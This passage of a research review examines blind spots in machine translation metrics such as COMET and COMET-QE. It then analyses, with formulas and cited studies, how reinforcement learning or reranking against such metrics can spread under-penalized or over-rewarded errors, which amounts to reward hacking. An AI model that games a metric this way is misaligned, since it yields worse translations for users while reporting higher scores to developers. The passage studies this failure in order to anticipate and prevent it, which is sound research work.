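| LaBSE | source | 91.7 | 98.5 | – |
| Log-probability | translation model | 83.0 | 93.5 | – |
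| ALTI | translation model | 84.9 | 98.7 | – |

LaBSE, which isn't a translation metric, turns the source and the translation into one vector each and measures the cosine of the angle between them. The last two rows use only the model that produced the translation. Log-probability is the average of $\log P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$ over the output tokens, so it is low when the model assigned low probability to its own output. ALTI estimates how much the source contributed to each new word, compared with the words already generated.

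Most scorers separate fully detached translations from other translations well, but COMET-QE clearly does not. At a threshold that catches 90% of fully detached translations, only 6% of the translations COMET-QE flags are fully detached, compared with 70% for LaBSE.

How the pool was selected exaggerates this gap. The pool includes many of COMET-QE's lowest-scoring translations, most of which had ordinary errors, and these count against COMET-QE whenever a hallucination scores higher. LaBSE avoids this penalty because its scores weren't used to select translations. But the pool also includes the lowest-scoring translations from COMET and chrF, and both metrics still did far better than COMET-QE, so selection can't explain the whole gap.

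Strongly detached text is harder for every method to detect. COMET-QE failed on it too, and the translation model's log-probability beat even COMET, which had access to a reference translation. Dale and colleagues' score plots showed that neither COMET nor COMET-QE separated hallucinations from less severe errors. Only LaBSE clearly ranked full hallucinations below partial ones and partial ones below the rest.

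On repetitive text, by contrast, Guerreiro and colleagues found that COMET-QE did about as well as COMET. Repetition is visible in the translation itself, so a QE metric can penalize it without comparing meanings. A larger model doesn't always help. When given a reference, xCOMET-XL reached 92.2 on repetitive text, while the larger xCOMET-XXL reached only 84.4.

xCOMET's success with detached text probably owes much to its training data. Its developers added artificial hallucinations, in which they replaced the translation with an unrelated sentence or repeated a phrase up to ten times. The XXL version then gave more than 90% of fully detached translations a score below 10 out of 100. It also did slightly better over all hallucinations without the reference than with it. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that xCOMET relies too heavily on the reference, with which a hallucination may share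 some words. ACES found the same weakness in other metrics.

A detector has to apply one threshold to all sources, whereas a reward usually has to compare translations of the same source. COMET-QE did much better at this second task. Needle in a Haystack took 200 translations with low log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the alternative with the highest COMET-QE score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell to a third of what it had been. Selecting by COMET-QE also worked better than selecting by log-probability.

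This is encouraging for reranking, but most of these hallucinations happened by chance, and the same model could easily produce a sound alternative. Hallucinations fully detached from the source were the hardest to fix. Since COMET-QE had trouble with unrelated sentences in DEMETR, it may work well when most candidates are sound but give little protection against a policy that has started to produce detached text.

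### Other languages

All of these figures come from one language pair and one fairly small model. For *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues used a 600-million-parameter version of Meta's multilingual system NLLB-200 to translate encyclopedic text and noisier material, such as online comments, in 18 translation directions. They oversampled suspicious output and had professional translators mark hallucinated and omitted words. They graded hallucinations by length as word-level (one or two words), partial (at least three words) or full (everything except perhaps one or two words).

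The test measured how often a detector correctly ranked two translations of different severity. The best result was 0.89 for high-resource languages such as German and Chinese and 0.79 for low-resource ones such as Yoruba and Kashmiri. Most external scorers, which don't look inside the translation model, became much worse in the low-resource directions. One that compares the meanings of the source and the translation dropped almost to chance. The exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, which builds on sentence vectors for a very large number of languages. A scorer that reliably catches text detached from the source in German may therefore miss it in Yoruba.

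HalOmi provides little evidence about degenerate outputs. Its decoder could not repeat any sequence of four tokens, which suppressed repetitive output, and HalOmi excluded text that was garbled or in the wrong language.

### Fluent additions

HalOmi also shows that a sentence-level score can miss a small addition. In one Spanish translation, the system added "de Representantes" ("of Representatives") to "Speaker of the House". The translation's LaBSE score was 0.96, slightly higher than the 0.95 for a correct translation of another sentence. But when the system translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo", the score was only 0.63. The added "amigo" is a third of that translation, while two extra words in a long sentence hardly change its vector.

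The first of these additions is harmless and arguably helpful. Vasileva and Sim had the same difficulty with acronyms that a system had correctly spelled out. Penalizing every added word would lower the scores of good translations, so a metric has to distinguish clarifications from inventions, which can require the surrounding text.

One company's own quality estimation (QE) model often failed to detect additions in translations. Although it was trained on about 850,000 sentence pairs, including translations by language models, it labelled some translations with additions "Good" when the human label was only "Adequate". In a test set of 197 English-to-Italian translations, translators' comments indicated additions in 22. LaBSE was inadequate for detecting additions that were short and on topic.

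xCOMET does better on planted additions. Depending on the language pair and the size of the model, it judged between 3.7% and 10.7% of translations with added text to be free of errors. The larger version missed more than the smaller one in both language pairs. For reversed statements, the share was between 0.2% and 4.9%. So xCOMET catches most additions, but an optimizer needs only the ones it misses. COMET-QE, as its ACES results suggest, may even reward additions.

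### Hallucination by language models

Language models still produce the older failures. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a substantial number of repetitive outputs, as well as 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations when translated into Chinese. Only 5 to 19 of those sentences caused a hallucination in each of the other target languages. A difficult source sentence is therefore seldom the only trigger, and a developer can't make a policy safe in every language by removing a fixed list of bad inputs.

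Text detached from the source is still common in languages with very little training data. According to *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), hallucinations were prevalent when language models translated Dinka and Kanuri into English. They ranged from irrelevant text to correct translations with invented content added. Many had religious themes, and a few centered on a single key word from the source.

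Language models also produce refusals and commentary when asked to translate. Vasileva and Sim checked translations from WMT that human raters had scored between 0 and 10 out of 100, and found 54 with hallucinated or other surplus text. Most were either refusals, often because of swearing in the source, or explanations of the translation. Because the search covered only translations with very low scores, it could not show how often small additions occur. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) also counts refusals and output in the wrong language as hallucinations, a much broader use of the term than in the German-English studies.

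### Empty, nonsensical and wrong-language output

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested what happens when the output is barely a translation at all. They took the translations of an online system from WMT 2023 and replaced them with empty lines, with fluent but unrelated human sentences, and with those same sentences after shuffling the words. These are the average scores for German to English, on a scale from 0 to 1:

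| Output | COMET-22 | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.855 | 0.794 |
| Empty line | 0.353 | 0.537 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.264 | 0.307 |

On average, both metrics clearly separate real translations from other outputs, but the exceptions matter more when a metric is used as a reward. CometKiwi scored an empty line above the real translation of the same source in 8 of 550 cases, and COMET-22 did so in one. The score of an empty line also varied with the source, even though an empty line is equally useless for every source.

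Output in the wrong language scored much closer to correct translations. For English to Ukrainian, COMET-22 gave the Ukrainian translations 0.832 and Russian translations of the same sentences 0.807, even though it had a Ukrainian reference. Chinese translations got 0.540, still more than the 0.472 for unrelated Ukrainian sentences, so COMET-22 penalizes the wrong meaning more than the wrong language.

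Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2024), in *MSLC24*, compared German, Spanish and mixed German-Spanish translations of ten English sentences meant to be translated into German. CometKiwi scored the German at least as high as the Spanish in only four cases, while MetricX-24 without a reference did so in all ten. Both usually scored the Spanish above the mixture. If CometKiwi were the reward, a policy that drifted from German to Spanish word by word would typically lose reward at first, but one that switched whole sentences at once would avoid that loss. The sample is tiny, so this is only a hypothesis about training.

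MSLC24 also found that MetricX-24 and xCOMET gave mid-range to high scores to empty output. When the source and reference were empty but the output was not, MetricX-24 scored some of the invented text as better than any real translation in the test.

A year later, the same team tested metrics on early versions of a Japanese-to-Chinese model, saved before it had learned to translate (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025, *MSLC25*). CometKiwi and MetricX-25 had some trouble ranking the worst of these versions. UvA-MT, a QE metric that uses the average likelihood a language model assigns to the translation, scored the very worst about as high as the best systems at WMT. The output was almost entirely unreadable, but its likelihood may have been high because repetitive text is easy to predict. Knowles and colleagues warn that this could affect systems trained on such metrics, particularly early in training.

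### Why unusual output gets unpredictable scores

A metric that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average human rating for each kind of input in its training data:

$$M^*(x, y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{rating} \mid x, y].$$

This holds only where there are ratings. If no rater ever scored an empty translation, the training loss is the same whether the metric gives it 0 or 0.5, and its score depends on how the network generalizes. The systems rated at WMT seldom fail completely. At the rate reported for Microsoft's system, a million rated translations would include only about 50 hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute COMET-QE's failures to a lack of bad examples. LaBSE, by contrast, was trained to rank a sentence's true translation above others, so its training included mismatched pairs throughout.

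A metric can also learn the wrong cues from its training examples. Zouhar and colleagues trained a version of COMET on translations tagged at the start with the year of their WMT round. Systems had improved over the years, so later years had higher ratings. At test time, changing the tag from 2019 to 2021 raised the average score of the same translations from 0.737 to 0.749. Nobody uses such tags in practice, but a policy could find subtler features that correlate with high ratings, such as the style of a particular kind of text.

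Adding bad translations to a metric's training data helps, but perhaps only with failures similar to those examples. xCOMET was trained on artificial hallucinations consisting of unrelated and repeated text. It now catches most output of this kind, but empty output can still score well.

These results suggest that when a metric is used as a reward, fully detached text should lose reward and become rarer, at least in high-resource languages and with metrics other than COMET-QE. Small fluent additions should often go unpenalized, and so should output unlike anything the raters saw, such as a good translation into the wrong language. The first prediction would be wrong if a policy trained on a reference-based metric learned to produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

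## Theory: when a blind spot becomes an exploit

How often a trained policy makes an error depends on how the metric scores the error, how often the policy made it before training, and how strongly training favors small gains in reward. A derivation shows how these quantities combine for the most common form of reward maximization.

### How training changes the odds of an error

Many reinforcement learning methods, GRPO among them, penalize the policy's distance from the starting policy, measured as KL divergence. The objective, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give it, looks like this for a single source $x$:

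$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x, y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the optimum, define a policy that reweights the starting policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(R(x, y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

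Now divide the translations of $x$ into those with a certain error and those without it. Suppose that every translation with the error gets the reward $R_E$ and every other translation gets $R_C$. $Z(x)$ then cancels, and the odds of the error become

$$\frac{p^*}{1 - p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}\, \exp(\Delta/\beta), \qquad \Delta = R_E - R_C,$$

where $p_0$ is the error's probability before training and $p^*$ its probability at the optimum. Training multiplies the odds by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, so the sign of the reward advantage $\Delta$ decides whether the error spreads.

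In one experiment with a smaller translation system, an off-target output (one in the wrong language) scored 4.58 when a correct translation scored 2.84, an advantage of 1.74. We can illustrate errors that lower the score with two penalties of the size that COMET applies to sampled translations, 0.024 for a changed digit and 0.270 for a changed noun.

| Error | $\Delta$ | $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Rate before | Rate at the optimum |
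|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-target output | +1.74 | 1 | 5.7 | 1% | 5% |
| Off-target output | +1.74 | 0.25 | 1,050 | 1% | 91% |
| Changed digit | −0.024 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 5% | 3% |
| Changed noun | −0.270 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 5% | 0.02% |

These figures come from different metrics with different scales, and the starting rates and values of $\beta$ are invented, so the table only illustrates the formula.

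The changed digit is an under-penalized error. Training makes it rarer, but much more slowly than its harm to the reader justifies, so it persists. If changed digits and changed nouns were equally common before training, changed digits would be about 137 times as common as changed nouns afterward. The off-target output is over-rewarded, so training makes it more common.

Stronger optimization makes under-penalized errors rarer, but it also makes over-rewarded errors more common. To reduce changed digits from 5% to 0.1%, $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.006. At that setting, the odds of any error with a reward advantage of just 0.05 would rise about 4,000-fold.

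The assumption of constant rewards within each class is clearly false for translation, where wording, length and other errors all affect the score. In general, the odds multiplier is a ratio of two averages over the starting policy's outputs:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(R/\beta) \mid \text{error}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\exp(R/\beta) \mid \text{no error}\right]}.$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. An error can therefore become more common even if translations containing it score lower on average, as long as some of them score very well. If rewards are normally distributed with the same spread for translations with and without the error, the spread cancels and the simple formula holds.

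The formula applies to each source separately. An overall off-target rate of 1% could mean that each source has a 1% chance of an off-target translation, or that 1% of sources always get one. In the second case, the optimum would leave the rate at 1%, even with $\beta = 0.25$, because the affected sources never get a correct translation and the others never get an off-target one.

### Three conditions for exploitation

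First, the policy must be able to reach the output. Training can't raise a probability that starts at zero, but language models seldom assign exactly zero to anything, so in practice the output has to appear among the outputs sampled during training. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling 7B, a chat reward model, would score highly. They calculated that a policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, yet have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from its starting model, a version of Llama, because the sequence was so improbable under that model. A translation into a neighboring language is much easier to reach, because a multilingual system can already write that language.

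Rarity offers limited protection, because the required pressure grows only with the logarithm of rarity. For the off-target output in the table to reach half of all outputs, $\beta$ must fall to 0.38 if the output starts at 1%, and to 0.13 if it starts at one in a million. An output that is ten thousand times rarer therefore needs only three times the pressure. This is true of the optimum but not of every training run, since a run that draws half a million samples will probably never produce an output with a probability of one in a billion.

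Second, the output must earn a higher reward than the policy's other translations of the same source. Omitting the final full stop meets this condition under COMET-QE, which tends to score translations higher without one, but getting a digit wrong normally doesn't. The advantage depends on how good the alternatives are. In the tests by Zouhar and colleagues, CometKiwi on average scored empty lines below real translations but above unrelated sentences. A competent policy would therefore lose reward by returning an empty line, while a policy that had already collapsed into unrelated text would gain reward.

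Third, the optimization pressure, which is $1/\beta$ in the formula, must be strong enough. Without a KL penalty, the number of updates plays the same role as $1/\beta$. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an update rule in which an output's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times a term that depends on rewards, plus noise. This rule resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing types in a population. If the reward terms of two outputs differ by $\Delta$ at every step, then $T$ small steps of size $\eta$ multiply the odds between them by roughly $\exp(\eta T \Delta)$, so training for twice as long has about the same effect as halving $\beta$.

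The formula needs a further correction for GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If the scores of eight translations of a sentence have a standard deviation of 0.03, a digit penalty of 0.024 becomes 0.8 after the division. The $\beta$ in a GRPO configuration therefore can't go straight into the formula, and the effective penalty changes as the samples become more alike.

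Even reranking can supply enough pressure to exploit a blind spot. If 1% of samples were off-target and the metric scored all of these above every correct translation, picking the highest-scoring of 128 samples would give an off-target result for 72% of sources.

### Errors that come with something the metric rewards

A policy can also make an error more often even though the metric penalizes it, if the error tends to occur with something the metric rewards. Suppose that smooth wording adds 0.1 to the score and a wrong number subtracts 0.024. In the starting policy, 5% of translations contain a wrong number. Smooth wording appears in 80% of these and in 20% of the translations with the right number. At $\beta = 0.05$, the rate of wrong numbers rises from 5% to 8%, because the gain from smooth wording outweighs the penalty.

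At $\beta = 0.01$ the error rate falls to about 2%. By then nearly all outputs have smooth wording, and the metric can score the ones with the right number higher. The rise in errors is temporary if the policy can get the same gain without the error. Some gains require the error, as when a policy makes a long sentence easier to read by leaving out a qualification. The policy would keep leaving it out for as long as the metric rewarded readability more than it penalized the omission.

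Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this indirect route with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $s = 1$ if an output has the error and $s = 0$ if it does not, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the error rate is then

$$\Delta p = \text{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

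Any error that is more common among the outputs that training favors will spread, whether or not it causes their higher reward. Similarly, for the KL-penalized optimum of a single source, the derivative of the error rate with respect to the pressure $1/\beta$ equals the covariance between the error and the reward among the policy's current outputs. In the example, this covariance is positive at first and later turns negative.

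Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. It did not when they were right 10% of the time or 25%, which is chance level with four options. The reward had no flaw, so fixing a metric's blind spots might not prevent every unwanted habit.

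The Price equation matched the measured changes closely, but Soubki and colleagues stress that it accounts for changes between two versions of a model and does not forecast them. In a second experiment, they tracked features inside a two-billion-parameter model. A feature's initial correlation with reward generally indicated whether the feature would rise or fall, but most of the change happened within three to five updates. For translation, this suggests comparing the rewards of a policy's own samples with and without an error before training starts.

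### When true quality falls

A growing error matters less if the translations improve in other ways, and researchers define failure differently. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases, so it starts at the peak of true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term reward hacking only when optimizing a proxy leaves a policy with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. A translation policy that became much more fluent but slightly less reliable with numbers might meet neither definition.

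Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a stricter question, namely whether an increase in the proxy could ever come with a decrease in true reward. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_i$ is the expected reward under $R_i$. If every policy that chooses at random among outputs is allowed, they prove that any two reward functions are hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

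A metric can therefore be hackable even if it ranks every translation correctly. Suppose a source has three possible translations:

- The correct one has a true value of 1 and a score of 1.
- A fluent one with the wrong date has a true value of 0.5 and a score of 0.9.
- An unreadable one has a true value of 0 and a score of 0.

A policy that produces the correct translation 60% of the time and the unreadable one 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both the metric and true value. A policy that always produces the translation with the wrong date averages 0.9 on the metric but only 0.5 in true value. The metric ranks the individual translations correctly, but it scores the worse policy higher because it deducts too little for the wrong date.

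This result is a weaker warning than it sounds, because it concerns which policies exist, not the path training takes. As $1/\beta$ increases, true quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the metric. If the metric ranks all translations of a source correctly, that covariance can't be negative, so the optimum's true quality for that source never falls as $1/\beta$ grows. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and they prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one non-trivial unhackable pair. Translation quality could still fall, because real metrics rank some bad outputs above good ones, and because a network that shares its parameters across sentences may learn a fluent style that makes it less accurate with dates.

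To measure the decline directly, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses from a policy, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized the policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and a starting score of zero, the gold score followed

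$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - b d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a' - b' \log d).$$

The curve for best-of-$n$, which works like QE reranking, was fitted using up to 1,000 samples and still held at 60,000. This curve and the one for reinforcement learning both rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the curves hold that far out, there is a wide range in which a policy is past its best but still better than before training.

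Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

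The fall itself says something about the errors in a reward. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid R = r] = \mathbb{E}[V] + (r - \mathbb{E}[R])\, \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

where $V$ is the true reward. Noise shrinks the gain but never reverses it. Since the gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise broke these assumptions or that something else was at work. Under-penalized errors resemble the harmless case, since on their own they only make improvement slower than the metric suggests. Over-rewarded outputs, and errors that accompany something the metric rewards, can produce a real decline.

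This experiment is only a partial guide to translation. Its proxies were trained on the policy's own responses, whereas a translation metric is trained mostly on other systems' output, so the policy may sooner produce text unlike the metric's training data. The gold score is an average, so it could keep rising while wrong numbers became more common. The gold model is also a neural network, so it may share the proxies' blind spots.

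### What a KL penalty can prevent

In the same experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, whether or not the translations improve, so it limits both useful and harmful changes.

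Kwa and colleagues prove that under some conditions the penalty may not even limit the harm. They write the reward as true value plus error, $R = V + X$, and ask how often $X$ is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. These policies produce outputs with enormous rewards just often enough to raise the average, and may not improve on the starting policy's true value. If $V$ and $X$ are both light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, true value grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero.

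Neither theorem describes translation well. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, and many current metrics have a limited range (COMET-22 scores fall roughly between 0 and 1, and a predicted MQM score can hardly exceed the score for zero errors). The two chat reward models they sampled also looked mostly light-tailed. The reassuring theorem requires errors in the reward to be independent of quality, but a metric's errors depend on what is wrong with the translation. For instance, COMET-QE's error is predictably positive for added phrases. The reassuring theorem also fits poorly because true translation quality has an upper limit.

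A bounded metric can still fail badly. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of an error can grow by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The off-target output in the table reached 91% with an advantage of only 1.74. For translation, a modest advantage for an output the policy can easily produce is a more realistic danger than an extremely high score for a rare one.

### Exploits that work on many sentences

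The odds formula treats each source separately, but a network learns from all of them at once. The update rule in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* includes a term for how much training on one output to one prompt affects other outputs to other prompts. Every batch can therefore reinforce an exploit that takes the same form everywhere, such as leaving out the final full stop. Changing a number is not this kind of exploit, because the right number differs from sentence to sentence and no single change would regularly raise the score.

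In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits in general-purpose models, such as reasoning about how to obtain reward, so applying the prediction to translation requires also assuming that language pairs and text types behave like separate environments.

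If updates for one language pair also affect the others, training on many pairs should favor exploits that work in all of them, such as adding a stock phrase that raises the QE score of any sentence. It should favor exploits that depend on one pair less, such as writing Russian when the user asked for Ukrainian. The prediction would fail if updates for one pair had little effect on the others, because each pair could then develop its own exploit.

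## Choosing among samples with COMET: the number and name errors that survive

If a metric deducts too little for an error, selecting translations with that metric should make the error rarer without eliminating it. Amrhein and Sennrich tested COMET for such weaknesses by using it to select among a translation system's samples, then counting the wrong numbers and names in the selected translations.

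They trained two translation models, German to English and English to German, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each of roughly 1,000 news sentences per direction, they drew 100 samples and used MBR decoding to choose one. They repeated the selection with four metrics: BLEU, chrF++ (chrF with short word sequences added) and two versions of COMET. COMET-20 learned from DA ratings, while COMET-MQM, from 2021, had extra training on MQM ratings.

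### What each metric selected

One German sentence says that a musician named Green left a band in 1970. MBR decoding with chrF++ selected a translation with the right year, but with COMET it selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In another sentence, the translation selected with COMET misspelled the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". In several such cases, most of the 100 samples had the right number or name.

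To see how common this was, Amrhein and Sennrich used software to extract the numbers and the names of people from every selected translation. They compared the numbers with the source and the names with a human reference, and computed F1 scores. The software makes mistakes, such as counting "15:00" as a wrong translation of "3 pm", so even the human reference scores only about 93 on numbers. They also checked every flagged number by hand, and the second column gives the share of numbers that were actually wrong, with both directions combined. Beam search, the usual way to translate without a metric, builds one translation by repeatedly extending the most probable partial ones.

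| Output | Wrong numbers | Number F1, to English | Number F1, to German | Name F1, to English | Name F1, to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | – | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | – | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET-20 | 7.2% | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET-MQM | 16.6% | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

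Selecting with COMET-MQM left almost four times as many wrong numbers as selecting with BLEU. The software's false alarms don't explain the gap, because they made up about 3% of numbers whichever metric was used. The evidence on names is less uniform, since COMET-20 did about as well as BLEU for translations into English but much worse for translations into German.

Beam search scored higher on numbers than any other automatic method. Random sampling produces more wrong numbers than beam search, and none of the four metrics removed enough of them to make up for that.

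In MBR decoding, the samples used as references contain errors too. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore also selected the samples closest to two human references. COMET-MQM's number scores rose to 91.4 and 86.0, which means much of its weakness depended on the flawed samples. COMET-20's scores hardly changed, at 90.8 and 88.8, so its weakness with numbers seems to lie in the metric itself, although it now matched BLEU for translation into English.

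### How much COMET deducts

The next experiment measured how strongly COMET-20 reacts to a wrong number:

1. Take the human reference as a candidate and compute its average COMET score against the 100 samples.
2. Change one detail in it, by adding, deleting or replacing a digit, or by replacing the whole number.
3. Score the changed version against the same 100 samples. The drop in the score is the penalty.
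4. Do the same with the letters of a name and with those of a randomly chosen noun, and average the penalties over all sentences.

The average penalty was 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for ordinary nouns. The scores were otherwise sensible on three controls. A second human translation scored almost the same as the first on average (0.022 higher in English and 0.014 lower in German). An untranslated copy of the source scored 0.593 lower when the target was English and 1.449 lower when it was German, and an unrelated sentence scored 1.277 and 1.560 lower, respectively.

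Poor samples don't explain the small penalties either. When Amrhein and Sennrich changed details in beam search output and scored it with COMET against two human references, the penalties grew to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns, but the penalty for numbers was still about a fifth of the penalty for nouns. BLEU, by contrast, penalized changes to numbers and names more than changes to nouns.

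The comparison with nouns may slightly exaggerate COMET's weakness on numbers. Changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, whereas changing a digit produces another valid number, so part of the noun penalty may be for bad spelling. Replacing whole words avoids this problem. A different noun lowered the score by 0.320 in English and 0.347 in German, while a different number lowered it by 0.064 and 0.040. The gap is still five- to ninefold, though a random noun is also more likely than a random number to make the sentence absurd.

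Ordinary differences in wording can outweigh a penalty of 0.037. The two human translations of a sentence differed in score by 0.111 on average, ignoring which was higher. If these differences follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.14. A translation with a wrong number would then outscore an otherwise equally good one with the right number about 40% of the time. For a wrong noun, the figure would be about 5%.

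### Why an earlier test found no problem

*Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021) had already tested metrics on wrong numbers, and COMET did very well. The test used Chinese sentences with two human translations each. One translation served as the reference, and the organizers damaged a copy of the other to check whether metrics scored it below the intact version. On swapped numbers, COMET-MQM reached a $\tau$ of 0.993, meaning it ranked more than 99% of the pairs correctly. BLEU reached only 0.715, or about 86% of pairs. Yet COMET-MQM, apparently the same version, left the most wrong numbers when it was used to choose among German and English samples.

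The two results are compatible because the WMT test, like DEMETR, compared translations that were identical except for the error, so a metric could pass by penalizing the error only slightly. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that real samples seldom form such pairs. BLEU, by contrast, probably misses a swapped number when the correct number is written differently in the reference, but when the correct number matches the reference, BLEU penalizes the swap heavily compared with other changes.

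The two studies also used different references. WMT used professional translations, and COMET-MQM improved greatly on German and English when it was given professional translations too. The contrast between the studies therefore reflects both the small penalty and the poor quality of the samples used as references.

In the same WMT round, COMET-MQM also did much better on artificial reversals of meaning than on real ones. When Freitag and colleagues changed only one word of a translation, replacing it with its antonym, the metric's $\tau$ was 0.996. They then collected 177 pairs of real English-to-German outputs where only one translation reversed a negation or sentiment, though the two differed in other ways too. COMET-MQM ranked 117 of these pairs correctly, while a simple count of the edits needed to reach the reference ranked 132 correctly. Most of the sentences contained toxic language,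 which may have made them unusually hard for a trained metric.

### Does COMET prefer wrong numbers?

Translations selected with COMET could contain wrong numbers because COMET rewards those errors, or because it fails to filter out the ones the translation model already makes. The difference matters because training spreads only errors that the metric rewards, directly or indirectly.

To distinguish the two, we would need to know what percentage of the numbers in the samples were wrong before selection, which Amrhein and Sennrich don't report. If it was 10%, choosing with COMET-20 made these errors less common and choosing with COMET-MQM made them more common, but if it was 20%, both made them less common.

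Every kind of change to a number lowered the average COMET-20 score, so the metric does not generally reward wrong numbers. But the penalty is small enough that choosing the highest-scoring sample could still leave many of them in place. For a rough estimate, suppose that the scores of 100 samples vary as much as those of the human translations, and that wrong numbers are equally common in good and bad samples. Selecting the highest score would then cut wrong numbers to a little over a third of their original rate. Samples surely vary more than professional translations do. With three times the spread, nearly three-quarters of the wrong numbers would survive, but only about a tenth of the wrong nouns.

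COMET-MQM is harder to judge because Amrhein and Sennrich didn't measure its penalties. The WMT result makes it unlikely that the metric scores translations higher because their numbers are wrong. It could still favor such translations indirectly if, with flawed samples as references, it gives higher scores to some quality of wording that tends to come with wrong numbers. Anyone who repeats the experiment could settle the question with little extra work by counting errors in the samples as well as in the selections.

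### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers

Perhaps COMET had seen too few such errors in training. Amrhein and Sennrich took the German-English and English-German system outputs in COMET-20's training data that contained a number or a name. They damaged the number or name and subtracted a fixed amount from the human rating, which was measured in standard deviations. This gave about 61,000 artificial examples, which they added to the 640,000 original ones. They trained three versions of COMET, each with a different deduction, and measured the penalties again.

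| Deducted from the rating | Penalty for a number | Penalty for a name | Penalty for a noun | Penalty for copying the source (to English, to German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMET-20 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 | 0.593, 1.449 |
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 | 0.778, 1.513 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.471, 1.142 |
| 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.306, 0.852 |

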